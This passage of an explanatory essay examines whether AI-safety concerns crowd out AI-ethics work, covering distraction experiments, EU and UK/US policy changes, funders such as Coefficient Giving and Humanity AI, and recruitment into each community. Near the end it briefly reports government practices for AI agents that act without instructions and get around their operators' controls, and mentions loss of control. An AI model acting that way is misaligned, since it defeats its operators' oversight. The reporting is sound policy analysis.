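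Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the February experiment, participants who had read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in May, when participants who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The June experiment didn't reproduce it, finding a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction that could easily have been chance. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

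This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but the study didn't test the effect of reading them for years. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a grant committee has to choose. The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

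News coverage of AI was not mostly about extinction by then either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 20% covered discrimination or toxic content. Another 20% covered failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. But these figures are for the whole period, so we can't tell from them whether coverage of discrimination fell after the spring of 2023. The researchers also had to leave out paywalled articles.

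A count of topics also doesn't show whom journalists treat as an expert. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, from autumn 2026, quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The article itself criticises interviewers for believing industry insiders too readily while ignoring critics or presenting them as mere sceptics. Interview time is close to fixed, so a ten-minute interview with a safety researcher takes up time that an ethicist could have had.

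Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, such warnings probably took little public support away from ethicists, but they can't have increased total support much either. That may have changed by late September 2026, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, politicians were rushing to propose laws on AI research.

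### Laws and official attention

Critics say that talk of extinction leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet and lets technology executives dominate the discussion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down. They point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after that year's open letters on AI risk, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

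These examples are evidence that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm. The extinction debate may still have drawn attention away from ethicists' concerns, since California's legislators might have spent their time on a different bill instead of the one Newsom vetoed. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but that is no reason to discount examples that anyone can check. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, calling it a barrier to innovation, so ethicists lost its protections because of a change of government rather than AI safety.

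For a broader sample, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports by American state committees they could find and compared the risks in them with those in a catalogue of research on AI risk. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the state reports and 70% of the research documents. AI that pursues its own goals, or goals in conflict with human values, came up in 48% of the research documents but in none of the state reports, so it didn't take space from discrimination there. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, so ethicists may have lost more attention to enthusiasm for AI than to fear of it. But most of these reports date from 2023 to 2025, well before the alarm of September 2026.

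The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out. But he, like Swoboda and colleagues, thinks an international meeting will naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as governments hold summits on climate change rather than local air pollution. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work.

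### Research money

There is less evidence about money. Grunewald found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics, made new grants to several ethics organisations in 2023, some of them months after the letters. He accepts that funders can take months to decide on a grant, and perhaps longer to respond to a change in public mood, so his figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding but not against a slow decline. Friedrich's students supported funding research on bias, but they don't decide how foundations spend their budgets.

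The source of the money for AI safety also matters. If the effective altruists who provided much of its early funding had never heard of AI risk, they might have bought malaria nets instead, which would not have helped an ethicist studying facial recognition. But a public research council or general foundation with one budget for AI and society could realistically fund either community. Crowding out is much more plausible there, and growth in the field's total funding could hide it.

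*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on why AI developers and academics neglect addiction and the loss of human skills, suggests that regulation, commercial interest and how easily people can identify a threat all affect which risks companies work on. A company that must obey anti-discrimination law, for example, has a reason to pay for work on bias whatever its executives believe about extinction. The researchers have not tested these causes, but any of them could change how much money ethicists receive.

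A better test would follow funders over several years and check whether grants for AI ethics fell at those that began supporting AI safety, relative to similar funders that did not. Researchers would need records of rejected applications as well as successful ones, because a list of grants doesn't show who stopped applying.

### The case for crowding out inside institutions

Someone who believes the distraction claim can accept most of these findings. The public may care about bias as much as ever, and total funding may have grown, but an institution still has to decide what its staff will work on and what its rules will require. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against distraction in individual minds, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators'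 attention.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the strongest example. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code sets out how they can comply. In March 2025 the drafters separated the risks companies would have to assess, which included loss of control and cyberattacks, from those they could choose whether to assess. According to an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, the optional risks included discrimination and threats to privacy and freedom of expression.

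The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the law, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. Bias does not require an especially capable model, so this reading favours the dangers that safety researchers study. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to the EU commissioner in charge, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), that they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary.

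According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters gave a different reason. They argued that developers can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and that firms building products on it should answer for rights violations. The optional tier also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, so the drafters weren't simply sorting risks by research community. They later compromised, leaving fundamental rights off the compulsory list but giving developers some duties beyond it.

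The March draft was a setback for ethicists that a survey of public concern would not have detected. It is less clear whether the extinction debate caused it. The drafters could have required companies to address both kinds of risk, since a list of duties has no fixed length, although each added duty costs companies money and gives them a reason to object.

In a second example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that others were dealing with those matters. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* includes a warning from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British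 research body that studies AI's effects on society.

Here too, a public body dropped an ethics subject while keeping work on severe dangers. But Kyle described those dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and the experts in The Independent attributed the change to a turn from safety towards national security. How much work on bias the institute was doing before the change is also uncertain, because its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in Fortune (2025) that its focus had been on security from the start.

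Both cases suggest that crowding out can happen. Häggström, in the 2026 book-chapter version of his essay, attributes the perceived conflict over a fixed pool of attention and money mostly to misunderstandings. He may be right about public opinion, where the experiments support him, but he is too confident about institutions that have to rank one risk above another.

### How belief in a fixed pool affects collaboration

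People act on what they believe about the pool of money and attention, whether or not they are right. An ethicist who thinks the pool is fixed has a reason to regard every grant to a safety researcher as money that AI ethics has lost. That ethicist would see giving a safety proposal a good review, or inviting its author to a workshop, as helping a competitor. The ethicist may like the safety researcher and think the work is sound, but still refuse to co-author a paper because it would raise the other field's profile.

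Such a person could turn down an offer that would benefit both sides. Suppose ethicists have $60 million of the earlier $100 million pool, and a joint application would attract $20 million from a new donor, with $15 million for safety researchers and $5 million for ethicists. The ethicists' share of the pool would fall from 60% to about 54%, but they would have $65 million to spend. Someone who looks only at the share will see this as a loss and may refuse to apply. Without the new donor, the pool stays at $100 million, which seems to confirm that its size was fixed.

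The belief that attention is fixed also affects safety researchers, because it leads naturally to the demand that they stop discussing extinction. This demand annoys the safety researchers Häggström talks to. A researcher who has heard it several times may stop inviting ethicists to join projects, and ethicists can then cite the lack of invitations as evidence that safety researchers exclude them.

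The suspicion has some basis. Friedrich calls worries about diverted attention a logical reaction to the situation, although he thinks they are misplaced in the case of AI. An academic who has lost a grant competition with one winner knows that the pool was fixed. Byrnes assumes in his argument about status that prestige is harder to expand than money, and he may be right. But it is a mistake to generalise from one competition to the whole field, and so to turn down a colleague who isn't competing with you for money or a place.

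## How donors and governments decide whom to fund

Good AI research can go unfunded because the subject doesn't matter to the funder, the funder's staff never hear of the applicant, no reviewer understands the methods, or the grant might look bad to people whose opinion the funder values. Hostility between the AI safety and AI ethics communities can contribute to any of these problems.

### What happens to an application

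In *Closing the Gap*, an essay on the split between the two communities, Leclerc imagines a researcher who plans to use mechanistic interpretability to find out how a language model encodes racial bias. Mechanistic interpretability means working out what computations go on inside a neural network. The method comes from AI safety and the subject from AI ethics.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its grantmakers start from a theory of what could go wrong. In their call for proposals on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they list extreme risks, such as misaligned AI permanently disempowering humanity or causing its extinction, and ask for work in six areas that might reduce them. A separate call in 2025 listed 21 directions for technical research. Leclerc thinks a proposal about racial bias and distributive justice would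 not match the funder's language.

The researcher could instead apply to Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, so racial bias is an easier subject to propose there. But Leclerc expects its programme officers to ask about effects on communities and not to understand activation vectors, the lists of numbers that record a network's internal state.

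Leclerc concludes that such a project fits neither funder, and that researchers who want to do it must hide half of their purpose from whichever one they ask. This is a prediction, since the essay cites no application that either funder rejected. It is believable even if there is no hostility between the people involved, because a reviewer who can't judge a method has a good reason to prefer a proposal that they can judge.

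Many applicants never reach a reviewer. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call on 25 January 2026. According to its notice, as copied by Granted AI, staff would spend more of their time finding and filling gaps in the field. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking describes a new scheme to find potential founders of AI safety organisations and mentions that staff at the leading AI companies are especially promising. Grantmakers who search for people themselves will mostly find those they or their friends already know.

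They also decide faster than they used to. A typical grant now needs approval from two people, including the one who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Someone with an unusual proposal now has fewer people to persuade, but is also less likely to reach a staff member who would argue for it.

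Humanity AI also began with organisations it knew. Its first pooled grants went to 12 organisations that had already shown they could shape the debate about AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. It planned an open call for everyone else in the summer of 2026.

Donors also worry about their reputations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, argues that Coefficient has narrowed what it will fund since mid-2023 because of the concerns of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Habryka thinks a grant must now be obviously low-risk, which rules out important but controversial work. Coefficient sent a written response but declined to join a recorded discussion. Its staff have said elsewhere that most guesses about why they turned someone down are wrong, and that they have funded hundreds of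 people who reject basic premises of Coefficient's work.

Habryka's complaint is about controversial projects within Coefficient's own circle, so if he is right, this caution also hurts safety researchers. On the ethics side, Leclerc suggests that a researcher who works with an AI laboratory's safety team may lose credibility with foundations that see the laboratories as part of the problem. That loss of credibility would result directly from the dispute, but Leclerc gives no example of it happening.

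### The donors behind AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up Open Philanthropy, and their money still dominates the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database on 1 December 2021 and found $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of it for existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. One donation of $55 million had funded the creation of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington.

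For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor on that scale. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund in February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. The fund gave budgets to outside people to distribute on its behalf, so an applicant's chances could depend on knowing one of them. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. Those grantees lost their money because of a fraud, not because of the dispute with ethicists.

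Coefficient has since grown far beyond either. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

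The foundation's head of grantmaking gives two reasons for the hurry: many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and the foundation wants organisations to be big enough to use a possible wave of new donations. Neither reason involves taking money from ethicists. The foundation says it will keep rejecting many good proposals, and that its main shortage is staff time, not money. A field in that position could in principle afford projects at its edges, but its grantmakers have little time to assess them.

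Some of the other donors are tied to AI companies. According to Leclerc, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, has granted about $152 million since 2019. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, has also begun making grants. Safety researchers who want to be independent of AI companies may therefore find it hard to avoid money tied to those companies' value.

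### The foundations behind AI ethics

AI ethicists have never had a single dominant donor. Most work at universities, which pay their salaries, and apply to research councils and foundations for their other funding. Independent institutes have been small by comparison. Leclerc reports that DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, started with $3.7 million.

In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it and nine other foundations, including Ford, Mozilla, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, would put $500 million into Humanity AI over five years. AP said they aimed to reduce wealthy developers' control over how the technology evolves. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders.

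The foundations give most of this money separately, each in one or more of the five priority areas, and the rest jointly through a pooled fund. The pooled fund announced its first $18 million in May 2026, with $8 million for the first 12 organisations and $10 million for the open call. It gave $500,000 each to DAIR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the AI Now Institute, which studies accountability for AI's effects on workers, the climate and government. The largest award, $3 million, supports a project led by the research institute Data & Society to bring communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should develop.

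Humanity AI has pledged $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed in 2025 and about a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026. Leclerc calculates that the pledge is about four times what Coefficient spends on AI safety in a year, but this compares five years of pledges with one year of grants. It also uses an estimate for 2025, $130 million, that is far below Coefficient's own figure. Resolution's grant was 20 times as large as Humanity AI's entire first round.

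Even this comparison has problems. Coefficient's totals include commitments that grantees will spend over several years. Humanity AI's pledge also covers journalism, the arts and schools, so only part of it will fund research on AI's harms. Totals for AI ethics leave out the salaries of hundreds of academics, whereas a safety researcher at a non-profit may depend on grants for their whole salary. That researcher can therefore have more donor money than an ethicist with a permanent post and still be easier to intimidate.

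The figures show that the two communities depend on different funders. A safety organisation that offends Coefficient may have no other source for a grant of the same size, whereas an ethics institute can still apply to MacArthur if it offends Ford. Those two foundations do, however, cooperate more closely than they used to.

### Grants that cross the divide

A few grants are open to people in both communities. In 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the budget as $10 million to $30 million and says that the programme would focus particularly on risks and benefits for people in low- and middle-income countries. It would support research and policy work but not the development of new medical tools. An ethicist who studies how AI affects poor patients could apply without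 addressing extinction risk.

That call amounts to 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in the same year, and it comes from effective altruism's older interest in global poverty. It is still evidence that the foundation will pay for research on subjects other than catastrophe.

OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) offers $50 million to non-profits that use or engage with AI in serving their communities. This money is linked to an AI company and available to people outside AI safety, but the fund is mainly meant to help organisations work with AI. A group that wants to hold OpenAI liable for its products would find the money awkward to accept, and OpenAI's critics could easily attack the funding.

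On the ethics side, the Humanity AI coalition gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and campaigners together for joint research, and the same amount to an AI programme at the Council on Foreign Relations. Both recipients could work on subjects that concern safety researchers, but the coalition's stated priorities don't include alignment or interpretability. Under "security", the coalition mentions driverless cars and automated lending decisions.

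These donors have supported meeting places and neighbouring subjects. But the researcher Leclerc imagines, who has a method from one community and a question from the other, would still have to persuade one of these donors to stretch its criteria.

### The publication of "Democratising Risk"

The best-documented case of criticism and funding pressure began among people who study existential risk. Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Luke Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. In their 2021 paper, they criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, the oldest and most influential in the field. They argued that it builds particular moral values into the analysis of risk and can recommend things that look dangerous to anyone with different values. They wanted the field to admit more approaches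 and make decisions more democratically.

Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the effective altruists' online forum, describes how reviewers responded to a paper Cremer had co-written before it was published. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers who were effective altruists argued with it carefully and improved it. Others accused Cremer and the co-author of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it.

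Some of the paper's opponents, often senior scholars, privately told Cremer and her co-author that criticising central figures could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, the same people tried to stop the paper. Others thanked the pair for writing it but asked not to be named in connection with it. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

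Funders replied on the forum within days. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, said he was sorry and offered to find money for other in-depth criticism of the movement. Another funder wrote that such criticism would not count against the two critics or their institutions in any decision he made. A third commenter said that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it also wanted to pay for critiques.

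These replies are good evidence that the leading funders did not want to be seen punishing critics, and nobody has identified a grant that they withdrew over the paper. The replies don't show what happens in private, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. But the pressure Cremer described didn't depend on the funders' intentions. Cremer said in the discussion that Open Philanthropy might treat critics well while researchers lower down, who had influence over junior colleagues' jobs and grants, acted as if it wouldn't.

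Several readers doubted the story's implication. One thought the paper was badly argued and too broad, and suggested that this explained much of the hostility. The same reader asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Outsiders cannot answer these questions because Cremer and Kemp protected the identities of those involved. Cremer observed that a reviewer's personal identification with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile reaction, but this was an impression from about 20 people.

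The readers then argued about whether donors should fund people who disagree with them. One said that funders should eventually stop supporting researchers who keep making bad arguments, and sooner if those arguments do harm. Another answered that research funding should never depend on agreement with the donor. A third asked whether that would stop an animal rights charity from preferring applicants who care about animals.

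The last two are both right, but about different decisions. A donor who cares about extinction can reasonably pay only for research on extinction. But if the donor pays only researchers who conclude that extinction is likely, it can't learn from their work whether that conclusion is true, because it has excluded anyone who would conclude the opposite. In practice the two kinds of funding are hard to tell apart, since a grantmaker who keeps assessing whether a researcher is "doing good work" may gradually start to reward agreement without noticing.

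The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics played no visible part in the pressure on Cremer and Kemp. They belonged to the same community as the donor and the people who tried to stop them. Some of their criticisms resemble those Gebru and Torres later made, but Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not hate longtermism or transhumanism and agreed with parts of both. If researchers at one of the field's central institutes found it this hard to publish, an ethicist with harsher criticisms might well decide that applying for the same money was pointless.

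### Researchers who refused money

Some researchers and organisations have turned down money because of its source. In March 2021 Luke Stark, who studied the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, declined a $60,000 award from Google. He was protesting against the company's treatment of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team. The organisers of FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of their conference that month, and in May the groups Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP said they would stop taking the company's money.

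In all of these cases, ethicists refused a technology company because of how it had treated other ethicists. The refusals had nothing to do with AI safety, but they made independent money more valuable to the ethicists who refused. Such money is part of what Humanity AI now offers.

A refusal between the safety and ethics communities would be different. An ethicist might return a grant from an effective altruist foundation, for example, or a safety group might decline one from the Ford Foundation. Such choices seldom leave a public record, because someone who objects to a donor can simply not apply.

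### Public money and the word "safety"

Governments must say publicly what they will fund, and for a while they could use the word "safety" to avoid choosing between the communities. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a term that different groups can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as one of the harms that safe systems should avoid. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 used the same word mainly for mass casualties and enormous financial damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order put both kinds of harm under one heading.

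That arrangement was useful to both communities as long as officials wanted to keep it. It also let a new minister change who qualified for support by changing a word, without deciding which community was right.

### The House letter of December 2023

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In December 2023, when the institute was barely a month old, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make through the institute. They were concerned about the quality of the research the grants might support.

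The letter named no recipients. Two people who knew of the plan told Politico that one was RAND, a large policy research organisation with ties to effective altruism (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST had not said whom it would fund, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

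Critics in AI ethics had made similar complaints about the standards of safety research. Some of the letter's wording may have come from that dispute, but there is no sign that the dispute caused the letter. It is normal for a science committee to ask whether a public agency should pay for unreviewed research, and the same question would apply to an unreviewed report on biased hiring software. The story of effective altruist influence came mainly from Politico.

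The members who had doubted the quality of the institute's first grants supported the institute itself and tried to get it more money. In February 2024 two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request for an extra $10 million to set it up, which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also signed (Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). In June 2026 the committee approved Obernolte's bill to give the institute's successor a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

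### The British institute after its change of name

Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a remit that covered the concerns of both communities. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent. By the time the government renamed the institute in February 2025, its remit no longer included bias.

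Peter Kyle's *Letter AI Security Institute* says that his department, rather than the institute, would deal with bias. It would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations use AI responsibly. Kyle gave no budget for either, so the letter doesn't show whether ethicists recovered elsewhere what they lost at the institute.

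He dropped bias as a concern but kept loss of control. Near the end of the letter, he cited Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that future dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. One would expect this result if safety researchers had won an argument inside the government.

But Kyle didn't use their arguments. He said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and he created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Fortune quoted him presenting the change as a step towards unleashing AI and growing the economy. In the same week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the name change another downgrade of ethical considerations, but did not blame safety researchers for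 it.

National security and economic growth explain the decision to narrow the institute better than the dispute does. The dispute may have made the decision easier to present, because people in both communities had spent years telling officials that bias and catastrophe were separate subjects for separate experts, and a minister could use that division to justify a narrower institute.

The institute remains well funded by international standards, with a budget in November 2026 about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press investigation. The American body gets $10 million a year, which would put the British one at roughly $80 million. The institute is a large public employer for British researchers who study cyberattacks or loss of control, but those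 who study bias have to look elsewhere.

### The American institute and its partners

In March 2025 NIST removed language used by both communities from the US Safety Institute's cooperative agreement with outside researchers. It cut "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills expected of them. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a report in *Wired*, says that the new agreement asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" and economic competitiveness. It also no longer mentioned tools for labelling synthetic content or tracing its origin.

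Smith (2025) objected in Tech Policy Press that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in models' output. The new language echoed a January executive order in which President Trump demanded AI free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the administration then used its July 2025 plan to tell NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's framework for managing AI risks.

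Officials deleted both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the list. If safety researchers had pushed ethicists out, only "AI fairness" would have gone. The dispute played no visible part in this change, and the term "ideological bias" comes from conservative criticism of technology companies and universities rather than from the dispute.

In 2025 the administration also renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's consortium of outside partners, which had grown from about 200 members to about 280, went quiet. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

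NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium when it relaunched the group in May 2026 to work on measurement, innovation and AI adoption. Any organisation with relevant technical skills could ask to join, on a first-come, first-served basis, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. This procedure doesn't openly favour either community, but the emphasis on technical skills suits an engineering group better than a civil rights organisation.

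One of the six new task groups still has "bias effects" in its title. Its job is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts by dealing with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. An ethicist could contribute to that work, but it is very different from studying whom a model harms when it discriminates.

The subject that safety researchers study has since returned under another name. After an executive order directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for AI developers that the center drew up with two security agencies. The practices deal with agents that act without instructions and get around their operators'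 controls. The consortium's task group on monitoring and containing agents commented on them.

Nothing similar has happened for fairness, so by late 2026 the American government was closer to the safety community's priorities than the wording of March 2025 suggested. The most likely explanation is that agents had begun to cause security incidents, which are hard for any government to ignore, and that bias had become a partisan subject.

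The center offers safety researchers little security, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center will change its findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money. Its partners in the safety and ethics communities have the same reason to worry about who reads their results first.

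### Federal grants for research on bias

Academic ethicists depend more on ordinary research grants than on any institute, and these grants are where politics has cost them the most money. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the computer science at American universities, began cancelling grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion or to misinformation. A study of whether an algorithm treats black and white patients differently can easily be classed as diversity, equity and inclusion work, whatever its technical content.

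The White House has since tried to make this kind of control permanent. In August 2025 Trump ordered that political appointees should have the final say on federal grants, including the power to end them. *White House seeks broad authority over federal grants* (Taylor) describes a rule proposed on 29 May 2026 to carry out the order. Appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it. They would use their own judgement and not routinely defer to others' recommendations, so an official could refuse a project that a panel of scientists had approved.

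Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has also discussed software that would check grants against the administration's agenda. He told a congressional hearing that he didn't think the government had yet awarded a contract to build it, and that no grant had been flagged that way, according to FedScoop. But he said his office was working with agencies to avoid paying for what he called "nonsense".

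Some Democrats in Congress dispute the White House's account of how far political officials already intervene in grant decisions. In August 2026 Zoe Lofgren's office published a letter in which she and George Whitesides, both Democrats on the science committee, accused the head of the White House science office of misleading them. They wrote that his office was absorbing hundreds of millions of dollars that Congress had meant for the NSF. He had testified that political officials there did not review the foundation's grant approvals.

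The AI safety community did not cause these cuts. The officials behind them object to research on race, gender and misinformation in every field, and would do so even if no one worked on AI safety. Safety researchers have been affected less mainly because private donors fund more of their work and their proposals seldom mention those subjects. Still, an ethicist who loses a federal grant in the same year that a colleague in AI safety wins one from Coefficient Giving could easily think the two events are connected.

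## How people are recruited, hired and pushed out

Most people who go into AI research first encounter the AI safety or AI ethics community through a student group, a website or a supervisor. By the time an employer reads their CV, they have usually picked up that community's contacts and vocabulary. Part of the gap between the two communities therefore opens before any employer or funder has a chance to reject an applicant.

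### Routes into each community

Much of the growth in AI safety came from people who set out to find and train others. A few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism.

A typical recruit might be a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on LessWrong and asks 80,000 Hours what to do next. The advice is often to apply for a fellowship. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair them with a mentor for a first research project. It also lists seven institutes, many of which take fellows or visitors. Prize competitions are another route into the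 field. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI.

80,000 Hours tells aspiring recruiters for the field that dedication to the cause is "critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others. That is sensible advice for recruiters, but whether employers should require the same dedication from researchers is more contentious. Those in favour argue that a researcher who doesn't share the mission may leave to do something that makes AI more dangerous, which damages trust and makes it harder for the old employer to raise money. Others think employers should hire whoever can do the job best. A test of commitment would also exclude people who doubt that AI could escape control, even if their doubts are well founded.

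AI ethics has no recruiting system on this scale. Most ethicists enter the field through doctoral programmes in computing, law, philosophy or the social sciences, present their work at FAccT or AIES, and then look for a job at a university, a research institute or an advocacy group such as the Algorithmic Justice League. This takes years, and a student depends heavily on one supervisor.

*Studying People to Study AI*, based on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, includes several accounts of supervisors discouraging research on how AI affects people. One doctoral student described an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human subjects because she feared colleagues would dismiss them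 as women's work. In both cases the resistance came from conventional computer science, not from AI safety. Harm to careers was also a smaller obstacle in the survey than these accounts suggest. Respondents rated it 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4 as a reason for not doing such studies, compared with 2.6 for lack of time.

Some students who feel out of place in computer science find AI ethics through one another. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its three authors felt alienated among computational AI researchers and found a more welcoming group of technology scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of them hosted a reading group there on Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL article, and they recall the session warmly. Like a campus discussion of *Superintelligence*, a session like this gives newcomers friends and a shared reading list. In this case, it also gives them a theory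 about people in the AI safety community before they have met any.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

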